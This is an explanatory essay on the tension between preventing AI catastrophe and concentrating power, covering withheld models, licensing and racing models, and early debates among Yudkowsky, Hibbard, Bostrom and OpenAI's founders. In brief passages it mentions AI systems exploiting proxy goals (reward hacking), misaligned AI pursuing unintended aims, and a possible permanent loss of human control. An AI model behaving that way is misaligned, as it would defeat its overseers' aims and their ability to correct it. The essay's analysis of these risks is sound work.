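# The centralization dilemma: preventing AI catastrophe without concentrating power

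## What the dilemma is

The centralization dilemma is a problem in the governance of artificial intelligence. Many measures that might prevent an AI catastrophe work by limiting who may build, use or release the most capable systems, but these limits can give the people who hold or guard those systems power that nobody else can check. An AI catastrophe here means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether caused by AI systems themselves or by people misusing them. The problem was largely hypothetical until companies began building models they considered too dangerous to release.

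On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not plan to make it generally available. The reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

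Publishing the model would have given its capabilities to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

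Withholding the model is hard to fault as a precaution against cyberattacks, but it gave Anthropic the ability to look for a way into almost any important program in the world. Some fifty organisations chosen by the company could use the model to defend themselves, while others, such as a regional hospital not on the list, had no access. In October 2026 Anthropic moved to three tiers of access, for which security teams apply, but it still controls the programme and the models. This difference in ability comes from the decision to withhold, and would exist even if everyone at the company were scrupulous.

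Mythos Preview was not an isolated case. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

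### The argument in four steps

Stated generally, the dilemma is an argument with four premises:

1. Wide access to advanced AI raises the risk of catastrophe.
2. Effective prevention limits access.
3. Limited access gives some group an advantage over everyone else.
4. Advanced AI can turn that advantage into lasting, unchecked power.

If all four premises hold, effectively preventing catastrophe raises the risk of lasting, unchecked power. The premises are about raised risks and what AI can do, so the conclusion is a tradeoff between two probabilities. They do not imply that the world must choose one disaster or the other, and hardly anyone in the debate thinks it must.

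Premise 1 covers two different dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon, and it becomes more likely as more people have access. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The risk of misalignment probably depends less on the number of users than on the number of developers and how hard they are racing, since a developer with close rivals has a reason to skimp on safety. A restriction that works well against misuse may therefore do little about misalignment. For example, withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but the company that built it still runs it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's examples of incidents involving unreleased models include the hack of Hugging Face,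 a site where developers share AI models.

The second premise may be true only for a while. Anthropic says it aims to let its users deploy Mythos-class models at scale once it has safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. If such safeguards work, wide access and safety become compatible, at least for that generation of models. There may also be ways to prevent catastrophe that barely affect access. In *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that some mix of regulation, international coordination and technical progress could avert catastrophe without anyone holding supreme power, though she does not claim that the tradeoffs vanish.

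Premise 3 has an exception. A rule that stops everyone equally gives nobody better AI than anyone else, although it does give someone the job of enforcing it. When a restriction is unequal, the size of the advantage depends on how long the restriction lasts and how fast AI is improving. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the advantage to grow. He argues that as progress speeds up, the same delay of a few months between internal use and public release will create a larger gap in ability, and the leading company will have less and less reason to release anything close to its best model.

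The argument depends most on its last premise. A better product does not normally let a company rule anyone, so AI must differ from other products in some way. The usual explanation is that AI could remove a leader's dependence on human labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leader of an undertaking that size must persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, and their ability to refuse is a check on the leader. 80,000 Hours points out that a group with a sufficiently capable AI workforce could do without them. The same guide names restricted access as a cause of the problem. Limits on dangerous capabilities could be very good, but if governments or companies design them badly, only a few executives or officials will have the most powerful systems. How they would then gain actual control is more speculative, but the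 possible routes include coups, overwhelming wealth and manipulation of what people believe.

### Development, use and oversight

People who argue about centralization often have different things in mind, and a proposal that centralizes one of them may leave the others alone.

Centralization of development means that only one or a few organisations are allowed to build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. The clearest example would be a government project with a legal monopoly on training these systems. Such a project could still license its models to hundreds of companies on equal terms, so many people would be using AI that only one body was allowed to build.

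Centralization of use means that only a few people or organizations are allowed to run the most capable AI, whoever built it. Project Glasswing centralized use in this way in April 2026. It did not limit what other companies could train, and Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon.

Under centralized oversight, one authority can inspect, license or stop AI work that others do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such a system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modeled on the US aviation regulator. Developers would have to submit any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute (chips and processing time) to a qualified third party for testing, and the government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Any number of companies could still build and sell AI.

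The opposite combination also exists. In September 2026, President Trump and six large AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A handful of firms did much of the frontier development, and the accord placed them under no binding authority.

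One kind of centralization can lead to another. A regulator that can block AI releases can also determine which companies survive if it is careless or partisan. 80,000 Hours notes that stronger government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

### What counts as concentration of power

Centralization of any kind becomes dangerous, in the sense used here, when it concentrates power. Power is concentrated when a small group can impose its decisions on everyone else and nobody can check or remove that group. Two more familiar things do not meet this demanding standard.

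One is market share. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises access through APIs in their working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an article by an employee of the AI company Reflection. Customers in such a market may well overpay, or depend too much on a supplier who can change the terms. But they can switch among the three providers, and courts and legislatures can bind all of them. Even Walmart, the world's largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to only about 0.6% of world output. A dominant firm would meet the standard only if its customers, its competitors and the state all lost the means to refuse it.

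The other is ordinary state authority. Every government imposes decisions on people who disagree with them, and Amodei grants that the state has a legitimate and often existential interest in protecting its population. Limits on state power separate this from tyranny. His American examples include several constitutional amendments and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce domestic law. He wants similar limits on the licensing power he proposes, which would cover only four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and would include protections against political favouritism. He worries that AI could bypass the older limits, for example if automated weapons obeyed an unlawful order that soldiers would have resisted. He is wary of companies too. The East India Company began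 as a trading firm and came to act much like a state, and Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments. He runs an AI company himself, so this admission goes against his own interest, though his proposals would also leave Anthropic free to keep building.

Two terms describe how far a concentration of power might go. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. Neither has to involve tyranny, because the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and an elected world government with working courts would count as a singleton.

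Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons to expect it from an AI-powered regime. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. And a regime that covered the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. The other side of the dilemma also carries a risk of lock-in, since a permanent loss of human control to misaligned AI would be at least as hard to undo. The tradeoff is uncomfortable largely because a large enough error in either direction might leave nobody able to correct it, whereas a society can try most policies and change them if they go badly.

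### What the main proposals would narrow

The proposals for preventing a catastrophe differ in what they restrict and in whom they put in charge.

| Proposal | What it narrows | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Which models developers may release | A government agency, or private testers that it authorises |
| Compute caps | How much computing power a developer may use to train a model | Whoever sets the cap and can verify the use of chips |
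| Restricted release | Who may use a finished model | The developer, which picks the users |
| A single project | Who may build frontier AI | The officials or executives who run the project |
| A moratorium | Whether anyone may build AI beyond a certain level | The body that enforces the ban and decides when to lift it |

The right-hand column contains two kinds of authority. A single project, or a company that restricts release, directly controls the powerful AI. A licensing agency's power comes from being able to refuse licenses, and it need not have any powerful AI itself.

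That second kind of power can still be large. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, announced in September 2026, would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier AI at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced AI would pause until the agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval to deploy it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Much would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. The term usually means AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task, but the bill's summary also applies it to systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers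 would call artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

Technical measures raise the same issue, because whoever chooses the measurement can influence which company must stop first. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better (covered in the trade press by Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The plan resembles a compute cap, except that Pachocki would measure a model partly by its perplexity, roughly how badly it predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026) objected on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki did mention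 other measurements alongside perplexity.

Five broad positions have formed around the dilemma, and they part at different premises:

- Keep the most capable AI in few hands. Those who hold this view accept the first two premises and regard the resulting inequality as the smaller danger. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills want frontier AI to stay inside the top companies.
- Spread capability and strengthen defences. Supporters doubt that limiting access is the best protection. Many favour open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it.
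- Slow or stop everyone at once, so that no group gets the advantage in premise 3. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.
- Let many developers build under central oversight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and asks instead for legal speed limits and outside evaluators within the companies.
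- Centralize for a limited time, until the world has reliable protection against the dangers of advanced AI, and then give the power back. This position accepts the advantage in premise 3 and stakes everything on the word "lasting" in premise 4.

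## How early writers on AI risk treated developers seizing power

People have been asking who would control the developers of advanced AI for about as long as the field of AI safety has existed. In the early 2000s the field amounted to a few mailing lists and one small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People in the field thought that an AI able to improve its own design might pass human intelligence too quickly for anyone else to catch up. The first team to build one would then in effect decide humanity's future, and critics asked what gave any team the right to do that.

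Between 2001 and 2018, writers proposed three kinds of safeguard against developers seizing power. Some wanted to build the safeguard into the AI's goals, so that the developers' own wishes would not matter. Some relied on principles that developers would adopt voluntarily. Others wanted outside institutions, above all elected governments, to restrain developers.

### Leaving the choice to the machine

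In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), included the critics' question in a list of frequently asked questions: "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" His reply began "Absolutely nobody!" He wrote that a mature AI would give its programmers' moral views no more weight than anyone else's, a property he called programmer independence.

To explain how it would work, Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers. The bottom layer is the mental machinery that at least 99% of people share, the middle layer is the abilities that vary along a bell curve, and the top layer is an individual's beliefs and personality. The AI would base its final goals on the two lower layers of all humanity and take nothing from the top layer of whoever programmed it. He expected that when the AI superimposed everyone's preferences, selfish wishes would cancel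 out because each one favours a different person, while the common wish for fairness would add up. If 95% of people think an even split is fair, and each of the other 5% wants the whole solar system, the 5% have no effect on the result.

An AI of this kind would hold enormous power. Yudkowsky thought it would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for the solar system that intervenes only when someone tries to harm someone else. He preferred this to many independent superintelligences because, with enough of them, one would be an aggressor. The AI would decide whether to become a Sysop. The concentration of power did not trouble him much, because he thought people abuse power due to a tendency that evolution gave them and that a designed mind need not have. This argument assumes that the AI's goals are right. An AI with slightly wrong goals could do terrible things with that much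 power even if power never corrupted it.

In 2004 he revised the goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, started from a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, since that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

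1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts how their wishes would change under those improvements, including how people would influence one another.
3. It looks for wishes on which the improved people mostly agree. This is not a plain majority vote, and a strong, settled preference of 10% could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.
4. It acts on what they agree on. If they agree on too little, it shuts down safely and visibly.

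Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. He guessed that people would want it to give them emergency help and time to grow up. Similar ideas appeared later in Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" and in proposals for "pivotal acts".

Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers who write the starting point would have a large influence, so he set rules for them. They could not adjust a running system to get a result they liked better, because that would amount to taking over the world, but they could turn it off: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first procedure failed, they could try others, up to about three in total. Choosing among three gives the programmers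 about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and he thought that going through sixteen to find a good one would be close to gerrymandering.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to rights. He refused to write in a bill of rights, even though he conceded that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He thought a programmer who decided which rights are inalienable would be imposing his own morality on everyone. Although the Last Judge could veto a terrible outcome, the programmers would choose the judge.

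### Giving nobody a reason to fight

Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first system. If its builders could give it their own values, every other group would have good reason to stop them or build one first. To argue that rival groups need not fight, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They consider what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew (Yudkowsky's description of himself) in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would ignore it. They need advice that each side would want the other to follow, and the best candidate is to distrust your present self and extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world. Both teams would then build much the same thing, and neither would lose much if the other finished first.

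Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether two careful projects would find nothing to fight over. He also left out a character he called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. No argument from mutual advice will persuade Dennis, and a developer who might seize power either already thinks like him or may start to when the chance comes. Such a developer can decline to use coherent extrapolated volition. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether a team had built it, because the safeguard was in code that the team controlled.

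Yudkowsky repeated this principle in a later blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, writing that "the good guys" do not give an AI a list of things the programmers happen to favour, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that regulation would make matters worse. He thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He also doubted that any law could both guarantee a friendly AI and be checked by a court. He expected Congress to demand restrictions that merely sounded unbreakable.

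Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the guidelines focused on the wrong people. He agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many would want AI to serve everyone. But he expected wealthy organisations to hire the researchers or buy their work, and thought governments might simply seize it. The most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the computers' owners would choose the AIs' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He also complained that the guidelines never rigorously defined words such as "valid" and "good", which left those owners free to define them. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected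 government, could force the owners to protect everyone's interests.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. On 29 May 2003, Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that learns and can perform more than a certain number of operations per second to start with human happiness as its only goal. An algorithm trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language would measure that happiness. He guessed that the threshold should be a million billion (10¹⁵) operations per second, which a single data-centre AI chip can now exceed.

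Hibbard's ideas for enforcement have aged better. By 2003 he had sketched a compute threshold, a licensing system and a single national project, and had connected all three to "the consent of the governed". In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build powerful learning machines. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters and stop working without an inspection certificate, and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would coordinate inspections. In the looser version, licensed private projects could also build such machines, but inspectors would sit on their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that they had complied.

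Yudkowsky attacked the regulation itself, arguing that an AI with this goal could satisfy it with drugs, or by replacing humanity with quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what really makes people happy, as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. AI systems trained on a measurable stand-in for a goal have since often exploited the stand-in, which supports Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy", meaning that an elected Congress could be dangerously wrong about AI and not know it. Hibbard responded that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

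Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would advance. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in days, inspectors will arrive too late, and the outcome depends on what the first team built. If progress takes years, officials have time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of assuming that AI would not rapidly improve itself, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied having said that AI would not rapidly improve itself. He said that regulating AI would not be simple, but pointed out that the public already expects government workers to oversee the design and operation of nuclear plants.

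Hibbard (2005) also objected to the 2004 proposal in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge, and argued that if the system then shut itself down as planned, nothing would stop another group from building a different one. If a small nonprofit got close to true AI, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government suppressed the work because it threatened American codebreaking.

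Hibbard (2006) put his objection most sharply in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email to a Stanford conference. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government. The question is fair, because a safeguard that exists only in one team's machine protects the world only if that team wins or something makes every other team copy it.

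Hibbard's own plan had a similar gap. He had named governments among the organisations that would give AI goals of political and military power, yet the strict version of his plan gave one government a monopoly. He relied on an aggressive public movement to keep the government honest, and on police who were neither lazy nor corrupt. He did not explain how the public would keep control of a government that already had the most powerful AI and no longer needed the public's cooperation.

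### Bostrom on singletons and the common good

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked what would follow if somebody ended up in charge of everything. In November 1998 he told a mailing list that he was still looking for "a really good definition" of a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government, elected or dictatorial, could qualify, and so could a friendly superintelligence or a moral code that enough people followed and enforced.

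This definition separates whether the world can act as one from whether a few people control it, a distinction that the word "centralization" tends to blur. Bostrom even saw a singleton as a possible defence against a developer seizing power. A state, group or individual with a decisive lead in AI might harm everyone else or take vast resources for itself, whereas a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly and also end arms races.

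The danger was that the singleton might be bad. Its people would have nowhere to flee and no better-run country to copy, and no rival state could overtake it. With good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever, a possibility the economist Bryan Caplan soon took up in his work on totalitarianism. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but his essay offers little on how to ensure a good one.

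In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Developers could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could write it into law later. A company could start by promising that profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to humanity at large. Almost no company expects to earn that much, so a company gives up little by making the promise early, but the promise is also weak evidence of what the company would do if it did earn that much. Bostrom acknowledged that the principle would eventually need specific, verifiable requirements, and he left those for later.

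### Whether openness prevents a monopoly

In December 2015 a group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, with another idea about how to keep AI from serving only a few people. Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In this view, rivals with the same tools would keep any one developer in check, and no regulator would be necessary.

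Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, publishing the research stops anyone from gaining too much power as its sole owner. But publishing also lets the most careless person set the pace, since everyone can use the latest designs and somebody will always be willing to skip the precautions. Alexander thought AI would probably jump quickly from below human intelligence to far above it and be hard to control, so he worried more about carelessness than monopoly. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about this within the AI safety community and called the fear of concentrated power over AGI justified.

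Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the fullest analysis of the period. He separated the control problem (getting AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good). He argued that publishing code and research would probably make the control problem harder to solve but might help with the political problem.

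Openness does harm by intensifying the race between teams. Suppose a safety mechanism needs another six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A team with a long lead can take the six months, but a team whose rivals have the same code would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same holds if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Openness narrows the gaps between teams, which makes it harder to accept either the delay or the slower AI. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

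Closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But Bostrom showed that openness could also help a small group win, depending on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms but computing power is scarce, influence will tend to follow existing wealth and political power. If computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, a small team can add that idea to everyone else's published work and win. If all research were secret, the same team would have to discover everything itself, which would favour large organisations.

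He was also sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them, and AIs built from the same published code might all share the same flaw. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and enough access for outsiders to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. That could make a developer easier to watch without giving its capabilities to its rivals. He did not say who the outsiders should be, or what they could do if they objected to what they found.

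### The promises made at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had argued privately about the same problem. Many of their emails became public in 2024 because of a legal dispute between Musk and the company. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk that they build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The benefits were meant to be distributed widely, but five people would decide what was good for the world when that was unclear, and Altman suggested that he and Musk be two of them.

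In January 2016, Sutskever responded to Alexander's essay by telling OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. Less than a month after the public launch, the founders had privately accepted that openness was temporary, so something else would have to protect the public from OpenAI itself.

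In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. That September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but his conduct in the negotiations made them doubt it. In the same message, they questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk broke off the talks and left the board in February 2018.

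In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". To address the racing that Alexander and Bostrom had described, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with similar values that came close to AGI first. It also said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

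These commitments are stronger than the common good principle because a leading developer made them publicly and in its own name. But the Charter left OpenAI to judge which concentrations of power were undue and which rivals deserved its help, and it named no outside body that could enforce the commitments. Everyone else therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurances, even though Brockman and Sutskever had declined to rely on Musk's assurance that he did not want control.

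## The case for keeping the most capable AI in few hands

OpenAI's founders feared what a single developer might do with AGI, but people who want to keep the most capable AI in few hands worry more about what many developers and users would do with it. Most of them accept that a monopoly is dangerous but think that danger is easier to manage. A company or government that restricts a model can relax the restriction later, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. If a copy could help someone kill millions of people, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful person who had one. Supporters of open access reply that people defending against such attacks would have the same AI.

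The case is that having fewer developers means less racing, fewer people who could make a fatal mistake, fewer targets for thieves, and less for governments to monitor.

### Fewer racers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the first mechanism into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions:

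1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up almost any gap in skill, but when µ is 10 it usually can't.

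Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only makes disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

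They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
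|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Knowing more about capabilities also tends to increase the danger, though when skill matters little relative to risk-taking and there is little enmity between teams, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

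Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the danger of concentrated power. If the winner built a safe AI and used it to rule the world, that would count as a success in the model. The losers' dislike of the result is included only as a motive for racing.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one arrives.

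There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Fortune (2026) reported similar behaviour in the industry. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Despite such pressure, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although Anthropic said that its own most capable models did not require a pause.

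It is less clear how few developers would be few enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models only two firms, which continually choose how fast to go, from pausing to racing at full speed. In the model, when the danger is low, firms that start out equal on safety will not both hold back permanently. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself. Merging five companies into two might therefore achieve little, which is one reason some people want a single project.

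A single project might not end the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that tentatively opposes such a project because it would concentrate power, points out that teams inside it could still race one another. China would also still be a rival. Pooling the West's chips might give a Western project a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when it mattered. But China might respond by pooling its own, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. The West would also lose the benefits of competition between developers, who scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

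### Fewer chances for a fatal mistake

The second mechanism would apply even if every developer were unselfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for the world and can each take some action alone. Suppose the action is releasing an AI model that would do more harm than good. If each of N developers independently has a probability p of misjudging this, the probability that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.05, the risk is 5% with one developer, about 14% with three and about 64% with twenty. In this unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, even if the typical developer judges correctly.

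*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. With 72 independent developers and the same 5% error rate, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 97.5%, though few of those programmes could have built a frontier model. But one developer's caution can be ineffective even when there are only a handful of developers. After Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

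The formula holds only if developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Frontier developers use similar methods, run similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If twenty developers always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5%, the same as with one. If they fell into four groups of five, with mistakes shared within each group but independent between groups, it would be about 19%. Reducing the number of developers therefore lowers the risk less when they tend to make the same mistakes.

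The judgment of the remaining developers matters as well as their number. A single project with a 20% chance of misjudging a release would be more dangerous than three independent developers with a 5% chance each, and a secretive project under orders to beat China could plausibly be that bad. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a joke rule that lets only the tallest member of a group decide. The rule removes the unilateralist's curse, but nothing protects the group from that member's errors. They find that a majority vote works better because it ignores the most extreme opinions. It would also let every developer keep building. They mention a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. However, a vote only works if everyone who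 could act alone accepts the result, which is easier to arrange among three companies than among twenty in several countries.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases shows how closely the unilateralist's curse is tied to concentrated power. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy let a security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether that was a mistake. They also admit that much of what is now regarded as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, so it is unclear whether the world would be better off if everyone had deferred to the group.

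### Fewer sites to guard and fewer developers to watch

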